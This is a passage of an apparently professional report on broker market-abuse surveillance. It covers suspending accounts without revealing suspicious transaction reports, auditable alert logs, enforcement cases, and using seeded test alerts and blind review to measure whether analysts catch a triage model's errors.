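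A separate Korean anti-money-laundering plan includes procedures to lift account suspensions promptly where appropriate, according to FinTech Global's *Korea's FIU unveils 2026 AML plan targeting digital asset risks*. Any scheme for suspending accounts over market manipulation would need the same procedures, because an account holder who can't move money during a price crash may lose more than the freeze protects.

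### Suspending a client without revealing a report

SEBI named both firms publicly on the day it acted, but a broker in the EU or UK can't let a client learn of a STOR.

Article 5(4) of the European Commission's 2016 regulation covers both reports the firm has sent and those it intends to send. It also bars the firm from telling anyone who doesn't need to know for their job, which could include the client's salesperson.

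Suppose the broker in the earlier example suspends the spoofer's account at 10:05 and files a STOR that afternoon. The client will notice the suspension. If the broker files a STOR every time it suspends an account, a client who knows this can work out that a report exists.

The broker can make a suspension less revealing by basing it on the client's trading instead of on the report. It could state in its contract that it will suspend any account that repeatedly cancels large orders just after trading on the other side. If it suspends 50 accounts a year under that rule and files STORs on 20 of them, a suspended client can infer only a 40% chance of having been reported. The broker can also give the client the rule as the true reason for the suspension, instead of inventing a technical fault.

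Asking the client for an explanation is riskier. Article 5(5) bars requests for information that would reveal the report, but not every question. A broker could ask all suspended clients why they cancelled the orders in question. A question that only makes sense if the broker is preparing a report, such as a sudden request for the client's employment details, would be much harder to defend. This is a reading of the wording, and a regulator might take a stricter view.

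A hold on only the suspicious kind of order is sometimes better than suspending the account, because it also lets the regulator keep collecting evidence. But a broker shouldn't leave an account fully open just to keep a suspicious transaction and order report (STOR) secret when other investors are losing £48,000 a day.

### What the suspended client needs

The client first needs reasons specific enough to answer. "Our system detected unusual activity" is too vague. A useful notice would say that five times between 10:00 and 10:04, the client placed orders to buy 40,000 shares, sold 2,000 shares, and cancelled the buy orders less than a second after the sale. A market maker could reply with its quotes for the morning and the limit that made it cancel the orders.

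The evidence should include anything that suggests the client did nothing wrong, such as large orders of theirs that did trade. The broker can withhold other clients' names and the exact thresholds that would help someone evade detection. SEBI hid other participants' names in its order but promised to disclose them to the two firms when they inspect the evidence. A broker usually can't disclose such names, but it can give clients their own order records without revealing whether a STOR exists.

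A time limit matters because the client bears nearly all the cost of delay. Suppose a broker suspends 50 accounts a year, ten of them wrongly, and each wrong suspension costs the client £5,000 per trading day. If suspensions last 15 trading days on average, innocent clients lose £750,000 a year. If someone had to decide each case within three trading days, and decided correctly, those clients would lose at most £150,000. At three hours per case, reviewing all 50 suspensions would take 150 hours of staff time a year.

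A suspension, like a temporary hold, has to end at its time limit unless someone renews it. Because a suspension can last several days, that person also has time to consider the client's reply, and should give fresh reasons for renewing it. Indian law limits the attachment of bank accounts to 90 days unless a court confirms it, but the provisions quoted in SEBI's order set no such limit on a trading ban.

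Those provisions also require SEBI to give the people affected a hearing, either before or after it acts. A hearing held afterwards is more useful the sooner it happens, and one on day 21 can't help a firm whose ban ended on day 20. For an ordinary brokerage client, a phone call the next morning with someone who can reopen the account may help more than a formal hearing a month later.

Finally, the client should be able to appeal to someone who didn't approve the suspension. In India, appeals go to the Securities Appellate Tribunal, which is outside SEBI. Lawyers told Outlook Business that the firms could argue there that a ban was out of proportion to an alleged gain of 37 million rupees. They also said the tribunal had allowed conditional trading in earlier cases.

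A small broker has no tribunal, but it can send appeals to a senior person outside the surveillance desk. That person should read the orders and the client's explanation before seeing the model's score or the first analyst's decision, as any second reviewer should. They don't need to know whether the firm has filed a STOR, so the firm can leave that out of the case file. They must be able to reopen the account that day, even if the analyst who suspended it disagrees.

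## Checking the records for evidence of human judgement

The spoofing alert from 10:04 may be five months old by the time a regulator inspects the broker. The analyst will have reviewed thousands of others by then and won't remember it. The inspector will have to judge from the records whether anyone thought about the alert, and the firm will have decided what to record long before the inspection.

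### What EU and UK firms must hand over

The European Commission's 2016 regulation gives an inspector three useful things to ask for.

Article 3(8) lets the regulator demand the analyses and reasons that firms must keep for five years. The files on trading that the firm didn't report are more useful, because the regulator already has the STORs.

Under Article 3(2), the regulator can also ask how automated the firm's systems are. An answer like "largely automated, with human oversight" would be useless, so an inspector could ask how many of last year's alerts software closed by itself, how many a person closed on the software's recommendation, and how many a person closed without a recommendation. The regulation doesn't require this breakdown, but a firm that can't produce it will struggle to show that its level of human analysis is appropriate.

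Article 2(5) requires an audit and internal review at least once a year, and a written record of the firm's arrangements and any changes to them. The regulator can ask for all of this too. The inspector should find out whether the auditor reopened any closed alerts, because an auditor who only confirmed that the firm has a review procedure doesn't know whether anyone follows it.

The regulator can still check the records when a broker uses a vendor. According to the regulation's preamble, delegation should not prevent the regulator from assessing the vendor's systems at any time. A broker whose vendor closes alerts should therefore make sure its contract gives it a record of every closure.

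### What American examiners look for

In the United States, both the SEC and FINRA examine brokers. *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), from FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces anti-money-laundering law, describes how FINRA examined the broker Canaccord Genuity. The examiners sampled individual trades, obtained written promises of improvement, and later asked for evidence that staff had reviewed particular surveillance reports.

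On 23 October, the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The priorities refer to AI as "super intelligence", in line with an executive order, but National Law Review points out that the legal standards haven't changed.

Examiners will look at firms' policies and procedures for monitoring AI in areas including fraud detection, anti-money-laundering compliance and trading, according to Mayer Brown's *SEC Division Of Examinations Announces Fiscal Year 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026). That list doesn't name surveillance for manipulation, but a tool that closes spoofing alerts could fall under fraud detection. WilmerHale's *SEC 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) adds that the SEC's examination leaders want to know how generative AI affects outcomes in firms' core functions, and whether firms still meet their existing "technology-neutral" obligations.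 A broker that uses a language model to review alerts would then have the same duty to supervise that work as a broker that employs 20 analysts to do it.

The SEC also plans to use AI in its own examinations. It has not yet named the tools or given dates, but it already has software that identifies potentially manipulative activity in certain accounts, according to Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026). An examiner could run such software on a broker's trades and compare the results with the alerts the broker closed, which would be a stronger check than reading the broker's policy on AI.

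National Law Review advises firms to treat documents from an examination as potential evidence, since they may be used later in enforcement or private lawsuits. A cautious firm that responded by telling analysts to write as little as possible would take a risk in the EU and UK, where a firm without written reasons has already breached Article 3(8).

### A log that an outsider can follow

These rules don't list the details a firm should record for each alert. The table shows a proposed log that would let someone who wasn't involved reconstruct the decision. In this invented entry for the 10:04 alert, the analyst overrules the model.

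| Field | Entry | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Spoofing rule, fifth round at 10:04 | Whether the rule works as the firm describes |
| Model version | Triage model 3.2 | Whether this version made the same mistake elsewhere |
| Data shown | Order book replay opened 10:06, options positions opened 10:10 | Whether the analyst had the evidence and opened it |
| Recommendation | Close, score 12, hidden until 10:16 | Whether the analyst had already formed a view |
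| Times | Opened 10:05:40, decided 10:17:50 | Whether there was time for a sound review |
| Reviewer | Name and role | Training, workload and authority |
| Decision | First judgement: escalate. Final decision: escalate | How often this person disagrees with the model |
| Reasons | "One of 300 large buy orders filled this month. Client's options gain £2,000 per penny." | Whether these facts are true |
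| Later changes | Second reviewer agreed at 14:20 | Who changed the record, when and why |

The log also needs entries for alerts that software closes, with "none" in the reviewer field. If it omits them, every entry will name a person, and an inspector who reads the whole log will wrongly conclude that people review every alert.

The system should record times automatically and add each change as a new line instead of overwriting the old one. It should also preserve the data as the analyst saw it. If the client's trading history updates every night, an inspector who opens it five months later will see trading that hadn't happened when the analyst decided, which could make the decision look better or worse than it was.

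The log reveals which clients the firm has reported, so access has to be limited. Article 3(8) requires firms to keep their analyses confidential.

### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

Suppose the inspector asks the broker with two analysts and 200 alerts a day for one month's complete log, because a firm that picks 20 example files will pick good ones. The log covers 4,000 alerts over 20 working days and names one of the two analysts as the reviewer of each alert.

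The easiest check is whether the staff had enough time to do the work. Two analysts who each spend seven hours a day on reviews have 280 hours in the month. At twelve minutes each, 4,000 alerts would take 800 hours. The broker explains that 1,000 of the alerts were duplicates, which take about ten seconds each. That is plausible, but the other 3,000 would still take 600 hours, or more than four analysts. Colleagues from another office may have helped, in which case the staff rota will show it and the log has the wrong names. Or most of the alerts may have been much simpler than the spoofing alert, which the inspector can check by reviewing a few.

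The log also contains 1,200 closures that took less than 20 seconds, although replaying the order book takes about four minutes. Duplicates account for 1,000 of them, which the inspector can confirm by matching the order numbers. For the other 200, the analyst may have studied the evidence in another program before opening the alert. That program should have its own record of who used it and when. A long review time doesn't prove that the analyst worked carefully, because the alert may have been left open over lunch.

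Identical wording is harder to interpret. In this log, 600 notes read "Registered market maker, normal activity." Firms use standard phrases to make files easier to search, and an honest client may trigger the same rule every morning for the same reason. The inspector can compare the note with the facts for 30 of these alerts. If all 30 clients were market makers quoting on both sides, the analyst was brief but accurate. If five weren't market makers, the analyst probably pasted the phrase without checking.

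On most days, about 60 alerts close in the last two minutes before the analysts go home. An analyst might have reviewed them during the day and submitted them together, in which case the log would show earlier opening times. Or the analyst might have examined a selection of weak alerts and approved the rest as a batch, in which case the log should show which ones the analyst examined. If it shows neither, the analyst probably closed them without review to clear the queue.

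One analyst agreed with the model on all 1,900 alerts where it made a recommendation. The model may be very accurate, or the firm may send the doubtful alerts to the other analyst. The log doesn't show how often the model was wrong, so a reviewer can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

Finally, someone edited 12 entries the day after the inspector's letter arrived. If the system kept the earlier versions, the inspector can see whether a manager corrected spelling or an analyst added reasons five months late.

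Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation, but that becomes less likely when several occur together. If the records of the 200 unexplained fast closures also contain the same sentence, and the closures happened just before the analysts went home, the inspector has good reason to reopen them all.

### Surveillance that existed on paper

Recent enforcement cases show that surveillance can fail at several points, some of which an alert log won't reveal.

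*FCA fines investment firm over market abuse controls failure* (Financial Institutions News, 2026) reports that trades worth about $3.05 billion never reached Dinosaur Merchant Bank's surveillance system between June and October 2024. The bank identified the gap in October, after the FCA's two enquiries about one client, but didn't fix the deficiencies until May 2025. The FCA took nine months from opening its case to announcing the fine, only about two months longer than the bank took to fix the deficiencies.

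An inspector who read only the bank's alerts would have missed this, because the missing trades produced no alerts. A better check compares the number of trades on each order platform with the number that entered the surveillance system. For the bank's new platform, the second number would have been zero. The written record of changes that Article 2(5) requires should also show how long a firm takes to fix a known fault.

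Thresholds can hide trading in a similar way. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions June 2026* (2026) describes a broker that set its spoofing and layering alerts so narrowly that they excluded some potentially manipulative trading. Its written procedures did not describe what staff should evaluate when reviewing an alert. In what appears to be the same case, FindKnowDo's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Manipulative Trading and Misleading Emails* reports that the system excluded potential spoofing orders entered more than one minute before the trade. A spoofer who entered the 40,000 false shares 61 seconds before the sale would not have appeared in the broker's log. Reviewers also rarely documented escalations, so an inspector would have struggled to tell what happened even to the cases they escalated.

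In other cases, the alerts existed but nobody reviewed them properly. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* describes a broker whose system generated more than 15 million alerts. According to FINRA, the firm closed nearly all of them without meaningful review and at times had only one employee reviewing them. Even at ten seconds each, reviewing 15 million alerts would take 27 analysts a year. The broker later added staff but gave them no written training or guidance, so their reviews were still inadequate.

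A broker can also miss a pattern that is obvious once someone sorts the alerts by client. On 5 November, FINRA fined a firm $4.2 million for a range of failures. According to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering, Identity Theft Prevention* (2026), one was that the firm didn't promptly investigate an account with nearly 13,000 alerts for possible manipulation. The alerts covered more than 100 stocks over about 18 months, an average of roughly 34 per trading day about one client. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

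### Nearly 400 false records

The Canaccord case shows why an inspector can't simply trust a complete set of files. Canaccord was among the most active US market makers in low-priced shares, which are often easy to manipulate. It relied on more than 100 different surveillance reports to find suspicious trading. Until late 2021, four employees, all with other duties, were responsible for reviewing them. FinCEN found that some reports went unreviewed for anywhere from months to four years.

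The employees kept the workload manageable by reviewing less. One daily report on low-priced shares could run to 50,000 lines, so the employee reviewing it filtered it to trades of more than 1 million shares that also made up over half of the day's volume. This filter would have excluded a manipulator who traded 900,000 shares at a time. Another employee stopped reviewing the report on wash trading, which often ran to more than 50 pages a day, and said they didn't know what managers wanted them to look for.

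FINRA had identified problems at Canaccord as early as 2013. In 2016 its examiners sampled more than 50 transactions and concluded from the firm's files that its follow-up didn't appear adequate. Canaccord promised improvements and made some of them. In late 2020, FINRA formally asked for evidence that staff had reviewed particular reports. One employee responded by falsifying nearly 400 documents. A second falsified other records and backdated some of the firm's policies. Canaccord later dismissed both, and FINRA gradually uncovered the extent of the wider failures.

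Canaccord's managers could have noticed the problem much sooner, because many of the reports never led to an escalation over several years. Neither of the two managers responsible asked why. Independent testers examined the anti-money-laundering programme every year but didn't identify the apparent gaps in the surveillance reports. This is a good reason to ask what an annual audit tested before relying on it.

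Canaccord admitted the violations, which included failing to file at least 160 suspicious activity reports. In the United States, these reports cover market manipulation as well as money laundering. Forman (2026) reports in *FinCEN And SEC Impose Historic Fine On Broker-Dealer For AML Violations* that the $80 million penalty was the largest FinCEN had ever imposed on a broker. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN Update*, FinCEN suspended $5 million of the penalty and credited $40 million in payments to the SEC and FINRA, which left $35 million for the Treasury.

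An automatic log would have made this kind of forgery harder, because the employee would have had to fake opening times and replay records as well as documents. Inspectors can make it harder still by comparing the log with records the surveillance team doesn't control, such as the firm's login records. If the log lists an analyst as closing 60 alerts on a day when they never logged in, someone else closed them or nobody reviewed them.

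### What a perfect file leaves open

If the log is genuine, it shows that the analyst opened the 10:04 alert, loaded the order book replay, and closed the alert twelve minutes later. It can't show whether the analyst watched the replay.

Written reasons used to help show that a person had considered an alert, because a specific and accurate note took some effort. An analyst who wrote that one of the client's 300 large buy orders had filled must have looked it up. But a language model connected to the order records can now write that sentence in seconds and vary the wording for every alert. Instead of 600 identical notes, the inspector would see 600 different ones, all of which might be correct even if no person had considered any of the alerts.

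The firm can keep some of the evidence by storing the model's draft separately from the analyst's edits. If an analyst accepts 500 drafts without changing a word, the inspector can at least see that the model wrote the reasons. But edits don't reliably show whether the analyst checked a draft, since a good draft may need no changes and an analyst can easily swap a few words without checking it.

A poor record doesn't prove that the analyst failed to think. An experienced analyst might recognise a client's usual trading, correctly close the alert, and write only "fine". The firm would have trouble showing that this satisfies Article 3(8), and the next analyst would learn nothing from the note.

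The inspector should therefore talk to the analysts as well as read their files. For example, the inspector can choose ten closed alerts, hide the notes and the model's recommendations, and ask the analyst who closed them to review them again and explain each decision aloud. At twelve minutes each, this takes two hours. If the analyst now wants to escalate four of the ten, either the original reviews were poor or the alerts are difficult enough that a careful person could either close or escalate them. Asking a second analyst to review the same ten can help the inspector tell which explanation is right.

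Even this shows only that the analyst can judge an alert while an inspector is watching. On an ordinary day, the same analyst has 100 alerts to get through and a model recommending that most of them be closed. To find out how well the analyst judges alerts under those conditions, the firm has to put cases with known answers into the queue without telling the analyst.

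## Testing whether reviewers catch the machine's errors

A complete log makes it easy to calculate the override rate, the share of the machine's recommendations that reviewers reject. The meaning of that rate depends on how often the machine is wrong, as it did for the analyst who approved 400 out of 400 suspensions.

### Five thousand recommendations and no overrides

Suppose a reviewer accepts all 5,000 of the machine's recommendations, and outside experts who check a sample estimate that 2% were wrong. The reviewer has then accepted about 100 wrong recommendations.

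A reviewer who misses 100 of the machine's errors in a row may still have a catch rate (the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer notices and corrects) slightly above zero. If the catch rate is *c*, the chance of missing all 100 is (1 − *c*)¹⁰⁰, which is 37% for a catch rate of 1% but only 4.8% for a catch rate of 3%. Missing all 100 therefore rules out a catch rate above about 3% at 95% confidence.

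The 2% is also an estimate. If the experts found ten errors in 500 recommendations, the true error rate could plausibly be between 1% and 3.6%. At 1%, the reviewer would have passed only 50 errors, and the upper limit on the catch rate would rise to about 6%, which is still close to no review.

A higher override rate doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer catches more errors. Suppose two other reviewers each reject 100 of the same 5,000 recommendations. One rejects exactly the 100 wrong ones. The other rejects every fiftieth recommendation to look independent, which catches about two errors and overturns about 98 correct recommendations. Both have an override rate of 2%, but the first has a catch rate of 100% and the second about 2%.

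In 2019, the ICO wanted firms' monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). Ghanem recommends comparing how often reviewers override the machine with its measured error rate, and argues that a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate isn't reviewing it. That conclusion is too strong when errors are rare, as they usually are among closed alerts.

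In the earlier example, the model closed 80,000 alerts and was wrong about five. A reviewer who checked 5,000 of those closures would have only a 28% chance of seeing any of the five errors, so the firm has to plant errors to measure how many the reviewer catches.

### Putting known cases in the queue

A seeded alert is a test case with a known right answer that someone places in a reviewer's queue unannounced. A firm could run the test in five steps:

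1. Build the case from trading that a regulator or court has already found to be manipulation. Move the pattern to another share and date, and change the prices and order sizes in proportion. Include all the evidence that a sound review needs.
2. Ask two outside experts to solve the case without a recommendation. Gaube and colleagues point out that catching errors depends partly on how detectable they are. If the experts can't solve the case, drop it.
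3. Attach a wrong recommendation with a reason that the model really gives, such as "Close, score 12, registered market maker."
4. Have someone outside the surveillance desk insert the alert at an ordinary time and keep the list of seeds secret. The system must intercept the analyst's decision so that nobody sends the regulator a false STOR or blocks a real client.
5. Count the seed as caught if the analyst escalates it for a relevant reason, and as missed if the analyst closes it. Record undecided alerts separately. Once the test is over, mark the seeds in the log and discuss the results with the analysts.

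The firm should also seed innocent cases with a correct recommendation to close them. Otherwise, an analyst could get a perfect score by escalating everything. To test reviews of suspensions, the firm can seed a case in which the model recommends suspending an innocent market maker's account.

### How many seeded alerts are enough

A reviewer whose true catch rate is 90% has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 seeds in a row, and a reviewer with a lower rate has a smaller chance. Catching 29 of 29 therefore shows, at 95% confidence, that the catch rate is above 90%. With 28 seeds the chance would be 5.2%, slightly over the 5% limit.

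In a test with 59 seeded errors, a reviewer has to catch all of them to show a catch rate above 95% with 95% confidence. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 95% would get a perfect score only 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). In general, a perfect score shows a catch rate above *p* at this confidence level if the test has at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln *p* seeded errors.

If the test allows one miss, the chance of passing is the chance of no misses plus the chance of exactly one. For 46 seeds and a catch rate of 90%, this is 0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵, or 0.8% + 4.0% = 4.8%.

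| Misses allowed | Seeds needed to show a catch rate above 90% | Seeds needed to show a catch rate above 95% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 59 |
| One | 46 | 93 |
| Two | 61 | 124 |

Small tests often fail good reviewers. Someone who catches 95% of errors has only a 23% chance of catching 29 of 29. With 61 seeded errors and two misses allowed, the same person has a 41% chance of passing. A single miss in 29 therefore doesn't show that a reviewer is poor. It takes seven misses in 29 to show, with the same confidence, that the catch rate is below 90%, so one to six misses are inconclusive.

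The result also applies only to the people and kinds of case tested. If six analysts share 60 seeds and catch them all, the team's average catch rate is above 95%. But each analyst saw only ten seeds, and catching all ten shows only that an individual's catch rate is above 74%. If all 60 seeds are copies of one spoof, the test shows very little about wash trading or marking the close.

### What airports learned from test images

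Airports have used seeded cases for years. Their X-ray machines occasionally add the image of a bomb, gun or knife to the picture of a passenger's bag and record whether the security screener notices it. In *One year later*, Schwaninger and Wales say the idea is older than airport screening, citing a 1964 discussion of radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

In the largest test of the method, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many images each person must see before their score reliably separates good screeners from weak ones.

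About 100 images per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between people and the rest from chance. Buser and colleagues say a reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. For decisions that affect individuals, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend at least 0.8, which required an average of 214 images.

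An analyst who reviews 35 alerts a day sees about 3,850 in half a year. 214 seeds would take up 5.6% of that queue and nearly 43 hours of the analyst's time. Most firms probably can't spare that time, so they should use seeds mainly to judge the team, and treat an individual's low score as a reason to review that person's work.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who scored higher on the test images also did better in the covert tests. For a screener with an average chance of finding the item, about 79%, a score one standard deviation higher would mean a chance of roughly 85%.

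But screeners found a smaller share of the covert items than of the test images, so a 90% score on test images doesn't mean a screener will find 90% of real threats. Seeded alerts may similarly be better for comparing teams, or tracking one team over time, than for estimating how much real manipulation analysts catch. This evidence comes from a single airport, and finding a knife in a bag is a different task from judging a trader's purpose.

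### How close financial regulators have come

No market regulator appears to have said publicly that it puts seeded alerts in firms' surveillance queues, although one could do so without announcing it. The closest published example is in the FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), which describes how the regulator tested whether firms' software could recognise the names of people and organisations under UK sanctions.

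In the tests, 90% of alerts identified the right party when the names matched the official list exactly, and 75% did when the spelling differed slightly. These figures leave out names that produced no alert, so they aren't catch rates. The tests checked the software, not the analysts who review its alerts.

Banks' own model tests have a similar limit, because a bank could pass one even if its analysts closed every alert unread. Global Trading's *FCA* describes the FCA's review of how nine investment banks test their models for detecting front running (trading ahead of a client's order). According to PwC, most tested the models every year, and about half concentrated on the settings. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys reports that stronger firms in a separate FCA review of algorithmic trading randomly sampled closed alerts. However, such samples rarely contain a missed case.

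The ICO's *Human review*, part of its toolkit for auditing AI, comes closer to testing people. It suggests, but does not require, "mystery shopping" exercises that give reviewers deliberately misleading information. In drug development, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, also want firms to test human review as part of the workflow instead of assuming that it works.

### How seeded alerts can mislead

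Reviewers may recognise the seeds. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed airport test images to 83 screeners. In almost one image in six, the added item lay at an unnatural angle to the rest of the bag, which made it easier to find. The effect was small. They estimate that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

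They suggest adding the items to moderately full bags, where the items stand out less. A firm could similarly add its seeds to accounts with plenty of ordinary trading, because an account that opened yesterday and traded once will look strange. Analysts may also recognize a seed based on a famous enforcement case, so the firm should change more than the name.

The firm can check whether analysts can tell seeded alerts from real ones. Before revealing the results, it shows an analyst 40 past alerts, half of them seeded, and asks which ones were tests. An analyst who guessed would get about 20 right. If the analyst gets 26 or more, which happens by chance only about 4% of the time, the seeded alerts are probably too easy to recognise.

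Frequent seeds can also make reviewers more vigilant. If 1% of alerts are seeds and only 0.1% are real, analysts will see ten times as many tests as real cases and may start looking for the tests. This improves surveillance while the seeding continues, but the score won't measure how analysts perform without it. The simplest solution is to seed at a steady rate all year, so that analysts are tested under their normal working conditions. A burst of seeds just before an inspection would measure only how they behave during the burst.

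Analysts may relax once they think they have found that day's seed. Buser and colleagues describe a related risk at airports, where screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no test image. The number of seeds should therefore vary unpredictably from day to day.

Seeds that are too easy make it hard to tell reviewers apart, because most reviewers score well. At the airport, the average score rose over the four years, possibly because screeners improved, got to know the images, or both. As more screeners approached a perfect score, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

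A firm can grade its seeded cases by how often the outside experts solve them, then report the catch rate for each level of difficulty. The FCA faced a similar problem when it planted money-laundering patterns in artificial data, work covered in its *Synthetic data anti money laundering project report* (2026). According to A-Team Insight, tests found that the patterns covered a useful range of difficulty and were neither too obvious nor too obscure.

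Even difficult seeds may differ from the model's own mistakes. Ghanem proposes dividing a reviewer's miss rate on the model's own errors by their miss rate on independently seeded ones. Suppose analysts miss 30% of the model's wrong closures and 10% of seeds taken from enforcement cases. The ratio is 3, which suggests that the analysts tend to miss the same things as the model, and that testing with seeds alone would have greatly overstated how well they catch its errors. When anyone discovers a real model error, the firm should turn it into a new seed.

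Finally, people may aim for a good score rather than good reviews. In its sanctions report, the FCA describes analysts at a bank who skipped compulsory escalation steps because they were under pressure to meet internal targets. A bonus for catching seeds could instead lead analysts to escalate almost everything, which would show up in their results on the innocent seeds.

A firm could also train its model on the seeds, or choose only cases it knows its analysts can solve. Ghanem recommends keeping test cases secret and changing them regularly. For an inspection, the regulator should supply at least some of the cases and give them only to the person who inserts them.

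### Reviewing the same alerts blind

Outside experts can review alerts that the firm's analysts have already decided, without seeing the decision or the machine's recommendation. The firm in the first example could have measured its 2% error rate this way. One expert would need 100 hours to review 500 alerts at twelve minutes each.

Two experts should review each alert, because one expert's opinion can't be treated as the right answer. But the share of alerts they agree on can be misleading. If each expert flagged 5% of the alerts at random, they would still agree on about 90%, because both would leave most alerts closed. A more useful measure is the share of one expert's flagged alerts that the other also flagged. A third expert can settle the disagreements.

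Blind review measures the machine's actual mistakes rather than seeded imitations of them. As with other checks on closed alerts, most of the sample should come from groups where mistakes are more likely. The firm has to adjust for this uneven sampling when it estimates the overall error rate.

### Comparing the firm's reports with the regulator's data

A regulator can find cases that the firm missed. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* describes a firm that had never switched on the news feed its system needed to detect insider dealing, so the system generated no insider-dealing alerts for more than three years. The firm discovered the fault only when the FCA asked about unreported suspicious trading.

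Seeds placed directly in the alert queue wouldn't have revealed the problem, because they bypass the faulty part of the system. A seed placed in the trading data, with a matching news item in the feed, would have revealed it as soon as the expected alert failed to appear. Firms therefore also need a few seeds of this kind.

Regulators can make the same comparison systematically. Suppose venues and other brokers reported 40 cases of suspected manipulation last year involving orders sent through one broker, and that broker reported 28 of them. Of the remaining 12, its system generated no alert for five, the model closed the alert for four, and an analyst closed it for three, so only the last three are evidence about the analysts.

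The broker may have been right not to report some of the 12, because each firm sees different evidence. The regulator can ask for the broker's files on all 40 cases, so that the request doesn't reveal which trades other firms reported. The FCA is continuing its programme of supervising STORs this year, according to Grant Thornton's *FCA wholesale markets report aligning with FCA expectations*, and could make such comparisons as part of that work.

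### Practising a stop and a release

Correctly deciding to stop an algorithm doesn't help if the kill switch fails or nobody on duty is authorized to use it. In a drill the desk isn't warned about, the firm can run a test algorithm that places small, harmless orders, make it appear to malfunction, and time the response.

Suppose the alert appears at 11:00:00. The person on duty acknowledges it at 11:00:40, gets permission to stop the algorithm at 11:03:10, and cancels its last order two seconds later. The switch worked almost immediately, but the response took over three minutes, mostly because of the wait for permission. At Knight Capital's average rate of loss, a response that slow would have cost about $32 million. The firm should also ask the venue to confirm that no orders remain.

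The firm can test how long it takes to release a wrongly suspended account by suspending one of its own test accounts and having someone pose as an innocent client. It measures the time from the client's complaint until the account can trade again. If an analyst agrees within ten minutes that the suspension was wrong but the account stays blocked until the next morning, the analyst doesn't have enough authority.

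Showing that a stop works more than 90% of the time would take 29 successful drills, which is too many for most firms. Drills are mainly for finding faults, so firms should run them when faults are most likely. A drill on a fully staffed Tuesday would miss the kind of staffing gap that Citigroup had on a public holiday.

### Hiding the recommendation from some reviewers

A low catch rate doesn't show why analysts miss the seeds. They may defer to the recommendation, or they may lack the skill or time to recognise manipulation. A firm can tell these explanations apart by randomly hiding the recommendation on half the seeds. The firm must also hide it on a random selection of ordinary alerts, or analysts will soon learn that a missing recommendation means a test.

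If analysts catch 54% of the seeded cases when they see the machine's wrong recommendation and 83% when they don't (the figures from Bono's phishing experiment), the main problem is deference to the machine. If they catch about half in both groups, hiding the recommendation won't help.

A trial with 40 seeds in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Bono's. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 80% against 90%, would take about 200 seeds in each group. Small firms could pool their results if they use the same seeds.

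### Seven conditions an inspector can check

Ghanem lists seven conditions for effective oversight and gives an indicator for each. The last column of the table applies them to a broker. Ghanem reports no new experiment, so the list is a good source of questions for an inspection but not a proven test.

| Condition | Ghanem's indicator | Warning sign at a broker |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Catch rate on seeded errors when working unaided | Analysts miss spoofing even with the recommendation hidden |
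| Time | Typical review time compared with the time available, and the length of the queue | A sound review takes twelve minutes and analysts have four |
| Information | Missing fields in decision records | The records don't show which evidence was on the screen |
| Judgement before verdict | Share of decisions recorded before the recommendation appears, and how often the two disagree | First judgements always match the model's |
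| Vigilance | Catch rate on seeded errors over time, and override rate compared with the machine's error rate | The catch rate falls from 90% to 70% in a year |
| Organisational independence | Reporting lines and a register of conflicts of interest | Analysts report to the team that built the model |
| Authority to halt | Time taken to stop the system in exercises, and a log of drills | Nobody has tested the kill switch this year |

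### A twelve-week inspection

Suppose a mid-sized broker has 200 alerts a day and six analysts, who can spend twelve minutes on each alert. Its model recommends whether to close or escalate each one, and an analyst decides. After checking the log, an inspector could test the arrangement in twelve weeks.

| Weeks | Test | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | Compare the broker's STORs with the regulator's other data | One year of reports | About a week for one inspector |
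| 1 to 4 | Blind review by two outside experts | 300 past alerts | 120 hours |
| 3 to 12 | Seeded manipulation with a wrong recommendation to close | 46 seeds | 9 hours |
| 3 to 12 | Seeded manipulation with the recommendation hidden | 46 seeds | 9 hours |
| 3 to 12 | Innocent seeds with a correct recommendation to close | 46 seeds | 9 hours |
| 8 | Unannounced drills of the kill switch and an account release | One of each | 2 hours |

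The 138 seeds make up about 1.4% of the 10,000 alerts that arrive in those ten weeks, while airports add test images to between 1% and 4% of bags. The seeds take about 28 of the analysts' 2,100 available hours.

The next table uses a target catch rate of 90%. No rule sets this figure, and a regulator might reasonably choose another. The limit for innocent seeds is also a suggestion.

| Result | Likely meaning | Action |
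|---|---|---|
| Analysts miss none or one of the 46 seeds with a wrong recommendation | The team catches more than 90% of errors like these | Keep the arrangement and retest every year and after each change to the model |
| They miss two to eight | The catch rate could be above or below 90% | Study the missed cases and repeat the test with new seeds |
| They miss nine or more, but far fewer with the recommendation hidden | Analysts defer to the model | Hide the recommendation until they have recorded a judgement |
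| They miss nine or more in both groups | Analysts lack time, evidence or skill | Find out which, then shorten the queue, improve the screen or retrain them |
| They escalate more than a third of the innocent seeds | Analysts may be escalating almost anything unusual | Don't rely on the catch rate until this falls |
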